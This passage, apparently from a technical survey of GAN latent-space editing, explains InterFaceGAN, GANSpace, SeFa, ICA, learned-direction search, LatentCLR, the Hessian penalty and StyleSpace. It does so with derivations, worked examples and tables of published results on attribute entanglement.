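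### Overlapping directions and correlated attributes

A good boundary for age doesn't guarantee that the age edit will leave gender alone. To see when it does, suppose there are $m$ attributes. Put their unit normals side by side as the columns of a matrix $N$, and put their constants $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$. The vector of scores is then

$$s = \Lambda N^T z$$

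The random code $z$ has mean zero and covariance $\mathbb{E}[zz^T] = I$, the identity matrix. The scores therefore also have mean zero, and their covariance is

$$\Sigma_s = \mathbb{E}[ss^T] = \Lambda N^T\, \mathbb{E}[zz^T]\, N \Lambda = \Lambda N^T N \Lambda$$

The covariance between the scores for attributes $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j\, n_i^T n_j$. Dividing by the two standard deviations, $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$, gives their correlation, $n_i^T n_j$, which is the cosine of the angle between the normals. The scores are uncorrelated only if the normals are perpendicular.

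The same cosine determines how editing one attribute affects another. A step of $\alpha$ along $n_i$ changes score $j$ by $\lambda_j \alpha\, n_j^T n_i$, so in this model two attributes are entangled in edits exactly when they are correlated in random images.

Shen and colleagues point out that in CelebA-HQ, older men are more likely than other people to wear eyeglasses. If attribute scores are linear in a standard Gaussian latent code, a generator can reproduce this pattern only if the attributes' directions overlap. The boundary that best separates old from young may then come close to separating old men from young women.

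Under the model, the cosine between two normals should equal the correlation between the two scores in generated images. The researchers checked this by computing both for Progressive GAN and StyleGAN.

| Pair of attributes | Progressive GAN: cosine in Z | Progressive GAN: correlation in images | StyleGAN: cosine in Z | StyleGAN: cosine in W | StyleGAN: correlation in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
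| Age, gender | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Age, eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Gender, eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Smile, gender | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.42 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| Smile, age | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Smile, eyeglasses | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The prediction holds well for Progressive GAN. The cosines are slightly larger than the correlations, but both show the same three entangled pairs. The smile normal is nearly perpendicular to the others, as is the pose normal in both generators. In StyleGAN's Z, the prediction fails for several pairs. For example, the normals for smile and age point in somewhat opposite directions, although smiling and age are slightly positively correlated in the images. The SVMs were least accurate in this space, so the normals may be poor estimates. There is also little reason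 to expect scores to be linear in $z$, because the mapping network is nonlinear.

### Removing an overlap by projection

Shen and colleagues correct entangled directions by a method they call conditional manipulation. To change attribute 1 while preserving attribute 2, they subtract from $n_1$ the part that lies along $n_2$:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\, n_2$$

Take $n_1 = (1, 0)$ and $n_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine is 0.6, so a step along $n_1$ also moves attribute 2, at 60% of the rate of a step along $n_2$ itself. The part to subtract is $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$, which leaves

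$$n_1' = (0.64, -0.48)$$

A step along this new direction doesn't affect attribute 2, because $0.6 \times 0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.48 = 0$. It also has less effect on attribute 1, which now changes by $0.64\lambda_1$ per unit of $\alpha$ instead of $\lambda_1$. Part of this reduction comes from the new vector's length, which is 0.8. Even with the vector rescaled to length 1, a user has to move the code 25% further than before to get the same change in attribute 1.

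To preserve several attributes, InterFaceGAN subtracts from $n_1$ its projection onto the subspace spanned by the other normals. One example adds eyeglasses while preserving age and gender. Subtracting the separate projections of $n_1$ onto the age and gender normals would overcorrect, because those two normals are not orthogonal. With Progressive GAN's cosines, the resulting direction would have a dot product of about −0.25 with the age normal, so adding eyeglasses would make people look younger. Subtracting the joint projection makes the dot products with both normals zero and keeps about 71% of the original effect on eyeglasses per unit of $\alpha$.

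The example images are consistent with the algebra. Moving a woman's face along the original age direction also made it look male, while the corrected direction aged it with little change in gender. Adding eyeglasses along the original eyeglasses direction aged the wearer, and the correction prevented this.

Projection can always make the predicted side effect zero, and some effect on the target remains unless $n_1$ lies entirely within the subspace being removed. The existence of such a direction follows from geometry, so it is little evidence of how the generator behaves. It is more informative that Progressive GAN's images follow the linear prediction closely enough for the correction to work. This result fits the looser sense of disentanglement that Karras and colleagues use, in which attributes need their own linear subspaces but not their own coordinates.

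### Measuring side effects by re-scoring

Researchers can predict an edit's side effects from the angles between normals, without needing any edited images. They can also measure the side effects directly by re-scoring, which means running attribute classifiers on a set of images before and after an edit and averaging the change in every score. Doing this for each direction gives a table with one row per edit and one column per attribute. An ideal edit would have a large entry for its own attribute and zeros elsewhere.

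A side effect can be larger than the intended change. The cosine between two normals doesn't show this because it leaves out the constants $\lambda$. Progressive GAN's eyeglasses and gender directions have a cosine of 0.52, so in the linear model the eyeglasses edit changes the eyeglasses score by $\lambda_e \alpha$ and the gender score by $0.52\,\lambda_g \alpha$. If $\lambda_g$ were three times $\lambda_e$, the edit would change the gender score about one and a half times as much as the eyeglasses score. The gender edit would have a smaller side effect on the eyeglasses score, even though the cosine is the same. The rarity of eyeglasses could produce such a difference between the constants. If most faces start far from wearing eyeglasses, a moderate step may leave many of them without any, while the same step moves faces of ambiguous gender across the gender boundary.

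Re-scoring detects changes only in attributes that have a classifier, so an edit that also altered the background or the hairstyle could still appear to change only the intended attribute. If the same classifiers label the training faces and score the edits, mistaking one attribute for another affects both steps. For example, if a classifier mistook heavy eyebrows for eyeglasses, the direction learned from its labels would thicken eyebrows, and the classifier would then score the edit as a success. The scores also depend on the length of the step, since a larger step usually increases both the intended change and the side effects.

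Researchers have nonetheless adopted re-scoring to compare generators. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2022), for instance, use it to evaluate edits in *TransEditor*, a face generator with two latent spaces, and look for the largest change in the target attribute.

### Perpendicular directions in StyleGAN's W

The attribute normals are almost orthogonal in StyleGAN's W space, where no pair of the five attributes has a cosine above 0.07. The normals for age and eyeglasses have a cosine of 0.05 in W, compared with 0.72 in Z. Edits in W are also better disentangled, but by less than these cosines suggest. Shen and colleagues found that edits in Z and W had similar effects close to the boundary, but edits in Z disturbed other attributes more further out. For example, one person lost their eyeglasses during a long gender edit in Z but kept them in W.

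Some entanglement remained in W. Making a face older still tended to add eyeglasses, and making one face more feminine also made it happier. Projection can't fix this, because the cosine between the age and eyeglasses directions is only 0.05. Subtracting the eyeglasses component turns the age direction by less than 3 degrees, which barely changes the edit. In Z, where the cosine is 0.72, the same operation turns the direction by about 46 degrees, and it removed much of the entanglement.

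Shen and colleagues suggest that W stores some combinations of attributes from the training data as a single "style". An age direction in W can then include eyeglasses even if it is perpendicular to the direction the SVM finds for eyeglasses.

The covariance formula helps to explain how this is possible. It assumed that the code's covariance is the identity matrix, which is true in Z but need not be in W, because the mapping network can stretch and correlate the coordinates of $w$. If $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of $w$, the formula becomes

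$$\Sigma_s = \Lambda N^T \Sigma_w N \Lambda$$

Perpendicular normals no longer imply uncorrelated scores. Suppose $w$ has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.45. Let age depend on the first coordinate and eyeglasses on the second. The normals $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, yet age and eyeglasses have a correlation of 0.45 in the images, the same as in StyleGAN's images. The generator can therefore reproduce the correlation in its training photographs even when the two directions are perpendicular.

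In that example, however, moving along the age direction would not add eyeglasses, so correlated codes can't be the whole explanation. A boundary can also classify an attribute well without showing how to change it. Suppose nearly all codes lie close to the line $w_1 = w_2$, and eyeglasses in the image depend only on $w_1$. A boundary with normal $(0, 1)$ would classify eyeglasses almost perfectly, because $w_2$ is nearly equal to $w_1$. But moving along $(0, 1)$ would not add eyeglasses, while moving along the perpendicular direction $(1, 0)$ would. An SVM's normal would probably lie between the two, so the example exaggerates the problem, but it shows why a small cosine between two normals in W doesn't guarantee independent edits. Nonlinearity in the layers after $w$ could also cause side effects that no calculation with normals would reveal, and the published angles and correlations aren't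 enough to tell these causes apart.

### A direction for image quality

The label need not be a facial attribute. Shen and colleagues hand-labelled 4,000 of Progressive GAN's faces as defective, trained an SVM on their latent codes in the same way, and obtained a "quality" direction. In their example images, moving a defective face's code towards the good side of the SVM's boundary gradually removed the distortions.

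Bau and colleagues repaired images by switching off 20 artifact units without changing the latent code. Moving along the quality direction changes the code, and with it the whole first grid of numbers, so the generator draws a somewhat different face without the defect. Bau and colleagues evaluated their repair with FID scores and human ratings, but Shen and colleagues show only pictures, so the two repairs can't be ranked. The quality direction can also be entangled with other attributes, like any direction learned from labels. If Progressive GAN makes more mistakes on faces with eyeglasses, the direction away from defects will also lead partly away from eyeglasses, and a user who wanted to keep them would have to project that part out.

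## Finding latent directions without labels in GANSpace, SeFa and learned search

InterFaceGAN can find a direction only for an attribute that someone has already named and has a classifier for. Methods that work without labels first propose a set of directions, and a person then looks at what each one does to a few images and names the useful ones. GANSpace selects the directions along which latent codes vary most, SeFa selects those that the generator's weights amplify most, and learned search selects those whose effects a second network can tell apart.

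### Principal components of sampled codes

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a cloud of points and finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. To apply it to StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues draw a million random vectors $z$, pass them through the mapping network and run PCA on the resulting $w$ codes. This takes about two minutes. The components form the columns $v_0, v_1, \dots$ of a matrix $V$, and an edit is

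$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each entry of $x$ is a slider that stays at zero until the user moves it.

The same procedure would find nothing in Z, where random vectors spread equally in every direction, and BigGAN has no W. For BigGAN, the researchers therefore run PCA on the output of the first linear layer, with the image category held fixed. This gives components of the feature map, but a user can edit only $z$, so each component needs a matching direction in Z. Let $x_j^k$ be the coordinate of sample $j$ along component $k$. Linear regression then finds the direction $u_k$ that best predicts the codes from these coordinates:

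$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \lVert u\, x_j^k - z_j \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_j x_j^k z_j}{\sum_j (x_j^k)^2}$$

The right-hand side is a sum of the codes weighted by their coordinates, so $u_k$ points towards codes with large positive coordinates and away from those with negative ones. The edit is $z' = z + \alpha u_k$. Härkönen and colleagues also tried later layers, but the first layer gave more useful controls.

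In every model examined in GANSpace, large changes of geometry and viewpoint occurred only in about the first 20 principal components. Later components changed colours, backgrounds and details without altering the layout. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance and almost entirely determine a face's overall appearance. Some BigGAN components also carry over between image categories. One controls zoom in every category tested. Another makes images bluer, but this may suggest winter in one category and night in another.

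High variance doesn't mean that a component corresponds to one attribute. In the earlier example, age depended only on the first of two correlated coordinates of $w$, and eyeglasses only on the second. The covariance matrix and its eigenvectors are

$$\Sigma_w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_0 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1)$$

with variances of 1.45 and 0.55. PCA's top component makes a face older and adds eyeglasses at the same time, although the generator could do either alone. In this way a correlation in the training photographs can become a component.

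Härkönen and colleagues suspect such correlations behind several side effects of their edits. Turning a dog's head often opens its mouth, and one extreme of a gender edit seems to place the person in front of a microphone. They also compared their edits with InterFaceGAN's, picking out the matching edits by hand. The results looked similar, though theirs tended to be slightly more entangled.

### Restricting a component to some layers

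Component $v_1$ of the StyleGAN2 face model is the direction that turns the head but also changes apparent gender. If $A_l$ is the style matrix of layer $l$, restricting this component to the first three layers means

$$s_l' = s_l + \alpha A_l v_1 \;\text{ for } l = 0, 1, 2, \qquad s_l' = s_l \;\text{ for } l = 3, \dots, 17$$

Style mixing shows that these coarse layers control pose and face shape. The head still turns, but gender and identity change less because the later layers keep their original styles. A change in face shape can, however, alter identity somewhat.

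Leaving out the early layers can also help. Component $v_4$ changes lighting along with age and hairstyle, but applying it only from layer 5 onwards changes lighting more cleanly. Applying $v_{10}$ at layers 7 and 8 changes hair colour. These edits still generally change every style channel in the chosen layers.

BigGAN allows the same kind of edit if the user gives each block its own copy of $z$. Although BigGAN was not trained with mixed codes, changing $z$ only in later blocks still mainly affects colour and texture. Härkönen and colleagues found components for cloudiness, time of day and lushness of foliage this way, but judged BigGAN's layers more entangled than StyleGAN's.

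Applying one of 512 components to one of 171 possible runs of consecutive layers gives 87,552 possible edits in StyleGAN2, not counting differences in strength. The researchers explored these by hand with sliders, so their published examples show that good edits exist, but not what share of components would make good controls.

### Eight principal coordinates against eight random ones

To check that the principal components are better than arbitrary axes, Härkönen and colleagues took one $w$ code from a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, fixed its first eight principal coordinates and randomized the other 504. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background varied. When they did the reverse, the pose and camera angle changed and the appearance stayed roughly the same.

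GANSpace then repeated the test with randomly chosen perpendicular axes. Fixing eight random coordinates and randomizing the rest changed almost everything in the image, while randomizing only those eight changed almost nothing.

Part of this contrast follows from the definition of PCA. Eight random axes out of 512 carry 1.6% of the total variance on average, whereas the first eight principal components carry more than any other eight perpendicular axes could, so randomizing them is bound to have a larger effect. The split between pose and appearance is more informative, because variance alone doesn't explain it. However, the evidence for this split is example pictures, and it doesn't hold equally well in all models. In models trained on carefully aligned photographs, such as faces, the first few components often change identity as well as pose.

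### The directions with the largest gain

SeFa, short for Semantic Factorization, needs no samples at all. Shen and Zhou start from the fixed change $\alpha A n$ that a step along $n$ makes to the output of the generator's first affine map. If $An$ is zero, the image can't change. They therefore look for the unit vector that makes $An$ as long as possible:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^T n = 1} \lVert An \rVert^2 = \arg\max_{n^T n = 1} n^T A^T A\, n$$

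To maximize this while keeping $n$ at length 1, introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial n}\left[ n^T A^T A\, n - \lambda (n^T n - 1) \right] = 2A^T A\, n - 2\lambda n = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A^T A\, n = \lambda n$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^T A$. For each unit eigenvector $n$, $\lVert An \rVert^2$ equals its eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. To get $k$ directions, Shen and Zhou take the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues, which are perpendicular to one another, because asking for the $k$ best unit vectors without another condition would give the same vector $k$ times. The calculation takes less than a second.

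The matrix $A$ depends on the generator. In Progressive GAN, it maps $z$ to the first feature map. In StyleGAN, SeFa stacks the style matrices of selected layers, so it can restrict the search itself to those layers, whereas GANSpace applies that restriction only after the search. BigGAN uses both kinds of matrix.

A small example shows what the objective rewards. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

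$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^T A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 9, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1. A unit step along the first, SeFa's top direction, changes the outputs by about (2.12, 2.12), and a unit step along the second changes them by about (0.71, −0.71). If one output controlled smiling and the other hair colour, each direction would change both attributes.

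The direction $(2, -1)/\sqrt5$ is a cleaner control because it changes the outputs by about (1.34, 0), which would affect only the smile. SeFa does not select it because its squared gain is 1.8 instead of 9. The direction for hair colour alone is $(-1, 2)/\sqrt5$. Its cosine with the smile direction is −0.8, so a method that returns only perpendicular directions could never return both.

Gain also depends on how a network splits scale between successive sets of weights. In StyleGAN2, doubling one channel's style while halving the convolution weights it multiplies gives exactly the same images. However, it also doubles a row of $A$, which can change the directions SeFa finds. Scaling every row to length 1 would remove this dependence, but a channel with almost no visible effect would then count as much as one that reshapes the whole face.

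Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) make a related objection in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, that SeFa examines only the first projection of an already trained generator. The calculation leaves out the later layers, which turn the amplified change into something visible.

### How well SeFa's directions match human concepts

Shen and Zhou had ten annotators review the top 50 directions from each of three groups of layers in five generators. The annotators counted the directions that caused an obvious change and those that were semantically meaningful. The caption in *Closed-Form Factorization* assigns the smaller count in each pair to obvious changes. A direction is unlikely to be meaningful without an obvious effect, so the caption probably swaps the two labels. The table gives the counts in the more likely order.

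| Generator | Bottom layers: obvious, meaningful | Middle layers: obvious, meaningful | Top layers: obvious, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime faces | 12, 12 | 26, 26 | 50, 38 |
| Cats | 15, 14 | 28, 21 | 50, 47 |
| Cars | 10, 10 | 22, 16 | 34, 22 |
| Churches | 15, 15 | 26, 18 | 50, 48 |
| Streets | 9, 9 | 18, 12 | 36, 15 |

On this reading, 401 of the 750 directions had an obvious effect and 323 were meaningful. In the bottom layers, which control properties such as a car's rotation, no more than 15 of the 50 directions had an obvious effect, but annotators found nearly all of those meaningful. This fits GANSpace's finding that few components change geometry. However, "meaningful" is a looser standard than "disentangled", since a direction that changed both a car's rotation and its color could still seem meaningful.

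Re-scoring tests side effects more directly. Shen and Zhou applied it to 2,000 Progressive GAN faces, using directions from InterFaceGAN and SeFa. The two methods were about equally good at pose, which rose by 0.53 with InterFaceGAN and 0.51 with SeFa, with only small side effects. They differed more on three attributes that overlap in the training photographs:

| Edit | Method | Change in gender score | Change in age score | Change in eyeglasses score |
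|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Eyeglasses | InterFaceGAN | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Eyeglasses | SeFa | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

SeFa's rows for gender and eyeglasses are identical, so one direction evidently serves for both. (Shen and Zhou instead write in their discussion that age and eyeglasses share a direction, which doesn't match their scores.) The direction controls eyeglasses poorly, because it raises the gender score six times as much as the eyeglasses score. Shen and Zhou attribute this to eyeglasses being too small a variation to produce their own direction under SeFa's objective. In StyleGAN, SeFa did find a direction that removed eyeglasses from photographs, so this failure depends on the generator.

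InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses edit also affected gender more than eyeglasses (0.37 against 0.24), even though the method uses labels. Those labels did produce a direction that added eyeglasses more effectively than any other in the table. SeFa has the advantage of also finding directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, for which suitable classifiers are harder to obtain.

### When weights and samples give the same directions

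Sampling codes and decomposing weights look like different procedures, but on a generator's first linear layer they lead to the same result. Let $y = Az + b$, where $z$ has the identity matrix as its covariance. The covariance of $y$ is then $AA^T$, and PCA on $y$ finds vectors $v_k$ with $AA^T v_k = \lambda_k v_k$. With enough samples, GANSpace's regression gives

$$u_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^k z]}{\mathbb{E}[(x^k)^2]} = \frac{A^T v_k}{\lambda_k}$$

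Multiplying by $A^T A$ shows that this is one of SeFa's eigenvectors:

$$A^T A\, u_k = \frac{A^T (A A^T v_k)}{\lambda_k} = A^T v_k = \lambda_k u_k$$

Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, reach a similar conclusion by treating the rows of $A$ as data points. PCA on those points uses their covariance matrix, which differs from $A^T A$ only by a constant factor and the subtraction of the mean. They compared SeFa, GANSpace and this PCA of the weights on DiverGAN, a text-to-image generator. With 10,000 samples from the first layer used for GANSpace, all three methods gave almost identical directions on bird photographs and everyday scenes. Some directions were reversed, which makes no difference because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector.

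The equivalence doesn't extend to StyleGAN's W, where GANSpace measures only how widely the $w$ codes spread and SeFa measures only the gain of the style matrices. A direction could have a large gain even if ordinary codes hardly vary along it. Shen and Zhou compared the two methods on StyleGAN faces. SeFa did better on re-scoring (0.38 to 0.33), and people in a user study preferred its edits 59% of the time. The FID scores were nearly the same, at 7.36 for SeFa and 7.43 for GANSpace.

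### Independent components instead of principal ones

PCA produces coordinates that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. If points are spread evenly over a square, the two coordinates are uncorrelated however the axes are rotated, but they are independent only when the axes run parallel to the sides. When the axes run along the diagonals, a point far out on one diagonal must be near zero on the other. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses axes whose coordinates are as independent as possible, so it can recover the directions of the sides. PCA can't, because every rotation gives uncorrelated coordinates.

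Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, replaced PCA with ICA in GANSpace. They applied one randomly chosen direction to each of 1,000 StyleGAN2 faces and computed the FID between the original and edited images. With edit strengths of up to 3, the FID was 25.26 for PCA and 20.13 for ICA with 100 components. With strengths of up to 6, it was 33.33 for PCA and 25.43 for ICA. ICA with 20 components did slightly worse than PCA, with an FID of 25.48 for strengths of up to 3 and 35.16 for strengths of up to 6.

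These FID scores don't measure disentanglement, since a direction that left the images unchanged would score best. Palaev and colleagues judged disentanglement by eye and reported cleaner edits and new directions for body weight, brightness and background. In a second, lightweight GAN, using more ICA components reduced entanglement only slightly, and the FID scores hardly differed from PCA's.

It is also unclear how much more independent ICA could make the coordinates. Härkönen and colleagues had already measured the dependence between pairs of principal coordinates in StyleGAN2 and found at most 0.3 bits of mutual information, compared with 6.9 to 8.7 bits of entropy in each coordinate. The coordinates also looked nearly Gaussian, and ICA has no preferred axes in Gaussian data once the variances are equalized. If ICA's edits are cleaner, part of the reason may be that its directions need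 not be perpendicular.

Even perfectly independent coordinates would not each correspond to one attribute. Age and eyeglasses are correlated in StyleGAN's images, so a coordinate that tracked age could not be independent of one that tracked eyeglasses.

Zhang and Schomaker applied ICA to DiverGAN's weights instead of to samples, and also required the directions to be perpendicular. The method found the same rotation and pose directions as SeFa. Two judges compared edits of 100 faces and preferred ICA's more often for smiling and hair, which is modest evidence of an advantage for those two attributes in DiverGAN.

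### Learning directions that a second network can tell apart

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) learn the directions by gradient descent. They keep the generator fixed and jointly train a matrix $Q$, whose $K$ columns are candidate directions, and a reconstructor $R$. The reconstructor is a network that receives two images and predicts which direction separates them and how far apart they are along it.

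Each training example starts from a random code $z$, a random column number $k$ and a random shift $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6. (The researchers enlarge any shift smaller than 0.5, because tiny shifts barely change the image.) The generator makes one image from $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon q_k$, where $q_k$ is column $k$ of $Q$. The reconstructor sees both images and outputs a guess $\hat{k}$ for the direction and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ for the signed shift. Training adjusts $Q$ and $R$ to minimize

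$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\left[ L_{cl}(k, \hat{k}) + \lambda\, |\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}| \right], \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

The classification loss $L_{cl}$ is the cross-entropy, or minus the logarithm of the probability the reconstructor gives the correct direction. For example, if it gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8 and predicts a shift of 2.6 when the true shift is 3, the total loss is $0.22 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The gradient also reaches $Q$, so training can lower the loss by turning the directions until their effects are easier to distinguish. On handwritten digits, one direction at first changed which digit appeared, but by the end of training it mainly changed stroke thickness.

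When Voynov and Babenko left the column lengths free, the columns often grew very long, because a huge constant shift gives nearly the same image from every starting code and so is trivial to recognize. They fixed this by setting each column's length to 1, and in some models they also made the columns perpendicular. Without the shift term, some directions still collapsed all images into one. Giving the shift term too much weight made the directions resemble one another; for example, all of them zoomed.

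Even perfect recognition by the reconstructor wouldn't guarantee one concept per direction. Suppose one direction adds a smile and darkens the hair, while another adds a smile and lightens the hair. Reversing the first removes the smile and lightens the hair, and reversing the second removes the smile and darkens the hair. All four changes look different, so the reconstructor could identify the direction and sign of each shift without error, even though both directions mix two attributes.

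### Learned, random and coordinate directions

Voynov and Babenko compared their learned directions with random perpendicular ones and with the coordinate axes of Z. They trained a reconstructor for each set and measured how often it picked the correct direction. Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision also viewed each direction's effect on ten random images. They marked a direction as interpretable only if it worked consistently and affected a single, easily named factor. The rating is the average share of interpretable marks.

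| Measure | Directions | Digits | Anime faces | Progressive GAN faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor accuracy | random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Reconstructor accuracy | coordinate | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Reconstructor accuracy | learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Human rating | random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Human rating | coordinate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
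| Human rating | learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The reconstructor told the learned directions apart most accurately in all four generators, but its accuracy often did not match human ratings of interpretability. For anime faces, it identified 85% of the random shifts even though the raters found none of the random directions interpretable. For Progressive GAN faces, accuracy was 60% with random directions and 90% with learned ones, but the human rating was only 0.01 higher for the learned directions.

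The same gap between accuracy and rating appeared when the settings changed. On digits, accuracy was 0.88 both with and without the shift term, but the rating was 0.47 with it and 0.27 without. In BigGAN, 15 directions gave accuracy of 0.99 and a rating of 0.30, while 120 directions gave 0.85 and 0.69. Voynov and Babenko explain that a small set of directions is easy to distinguish even when each mixes several factors, so the objective does little to make them purer.

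In the table, BigGAN's coordinate axes scored a surprisingly high 0.66, close to the learned directions and far above the random ones, even though the distribution of $z$ is the same in every direction. A possible explanation is that the six chunks of $z$ enter the network at different depths. An edit along one coordinate therefore changes the input at only one depth, like GANSpace's layer-restricted edits, while an edit along a random direction changes all six chunks at once.

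The types of change fit this account. Raters classed 17% of the interpretable coordinate directions as geometric changes, 45% as colour changes and 38% as texture changes. Five of the six chunks enter after the first grid, where colour and texture matter more. Of the interpretable random directions, 84% were geometric, all of them zooms. The result doesn't necessarily mean that single coordinates are special within a chunk. To test that, researchers would have to compare the coordinate axes with random directions confined to one chunk.

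One of the learned BigGAN directions turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to label background pixels in generated images automatically, then trained a separate network on those labels to find the main object in real photographs. On a standard benchmark, the network's mean error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was competitive with methods using similar supervision. The direction must therefore have worked on enough images to be useful for training, although the researchers discarded images whose marked object covered less than 5% or more than half of the picture.

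Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, used the same search on a GAN trained on chest CT scans. Every version of the search found directions for eight properties, including rotation, breast size and position along the body, though the amount of entanglement varied. Requiring perpendicular directions increased the entanglement, and searching for 100 directions instead of 32 reduced it. With 100 directions, a larger reconstructor reached an accuracy of 0.952 and a smaller one 0.931, but the smaller one's directions were easier to interpret. The first author labelled the directions without any training in reading medical images, so a specialist might have recognized more.

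### Two other training signals

*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) compares changes in the generator's feature maps instead of pairs of images. For each random code and each candidate edit, it subtracts the original feature map at a chosen layer from the edited one. Training rewards an edit for changing the features in a similar way across different codes, and penalizes different edits for changing them in similar ways. Similarity is the cosine between the changes. An edit can use one fixed direction for all codes or a direction that depends on the starting code, for instance one computed by multiplying $z$ by a learned matrix.

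This objective also tests distinguishability and has the same weakness. In the smile and hair example, if the two attributes change the features by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the two mixed edits have a cosine of zero. A pure smile edit and a pure hair edit also have a cosine of zero, so the objective does not favor the pure pair.

Yüksel and colleagues asked 100 participants about 32 BigGAN directions. On average, participants answered "yes" for 17.43 directions (54%) when asked whether the change was obvious, and for 14.37 (45%) when asked whether it was meaningful. The headline figures of about 80% for both questions come from counting every answer except "no".

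Yüksel and colleagues also re-scored edits on StyleGAN2 faces. Moving away from smiling lowered the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.05 with GANSpace, 0.11 with LatentCLR and 0.50 with SeFa. This reverses the order of SeFa and GANSpace in Shen and Zhou's comparison. Different step sizes may explain the reversal, since Yüksel and colleagues note that edit strengths are not directly convertible between methods. They measured only the target attributes, so the scores reflect how strong the edits were but not whether they changed other attributes.

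The Hessian penalty discourages interactions between latent coordinates. Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, add it to the generator's training. For each output of the generator, it penalizes the mixed second derivatives

$$\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial z_i\, \partial z_j}, \qquad i \neq j$$

which are zero when the effect of changing $z_i$ doesn't depend on the value of $z_j$. An output equal to $z_1 z_2$ has a mixed derivative of 1, while for $z_1 + z_2$ it is 0. In Progressive GAN, this training made meaningful factors of variation line up with the coordinate axes of Z. The researchers also used the penalty to find directions in BigGAN. One side effect, according to *The Hessian Penalty*, is a tendency to switch off some latent coordinates altogether.

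Coordinates that don't interact can also still control more than one concept each. In the SeFa example, the outputs are $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$. Every mixed derivative is zero, so the penalty is already at its minimum, yet each coordinate changes both the smile and the hair colour. Wei and colleagues object that the penalty treats each output entry separately, which is not enough for changes such as shape, size and rotation, where many parts of the image must change together.

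## Editing single style channels in StyleSpace

A direction in W, whether it comes from labels, principal components or SeFa's weights, usually changes all 9088 style channels of StyleGAN2 at once. Wu and colleagues instead changed only one channel. They had some reason to expect clean edits, because their tests had found that single coordinates correspond more closely to single attributes in S than in W or W+.

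Testing thousands of channels by hand on many faces is impractical, so "StyleSpace Analysis" introduces two searches. The overlap search uses a segmentation network to find channels that act mainly on one region, such as the hair. The exemplar ranking uses a few example images to find channels for a chosen attribute, such as grey hair.

### Mapping where a channel acts

A very slight increase in one style changes some pixels much more than others. The gradient of the image with respect to that style gives the rate of change at each position, so a map of the gradient shows where the channel acts. The overlap search computes these maps by back-propagation, which also calculates weight updates during training. One pass gives the derivatives of one output value with respect to every style, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of positions. The researchers used a 32 by 32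 grid, which takes roughly a thousand passes per image, compared with about a million for a full map of a 1024 by 1024 pixel face.

A segmentation network divides the same image into regions such as hair, mouth and clothes, and each grid cell takes its most common label. To compare channel $u$ with region $c$, the search keeps the cells where the gradient is largest, as many of them as the region has, and counts how many fall inside the region:

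$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^d}$$

$G_u$ is the gradient map, $M_c$ is the set of cells in the region, and $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold that makes the gradient mask the same size as the region. With $d = 1$, the overlap coefficient would be the share of the region that the mask covers. Wu and colleagues set $d = 2$ to give small regions more weight, because a large overlap between two small areas indicates precise localization.

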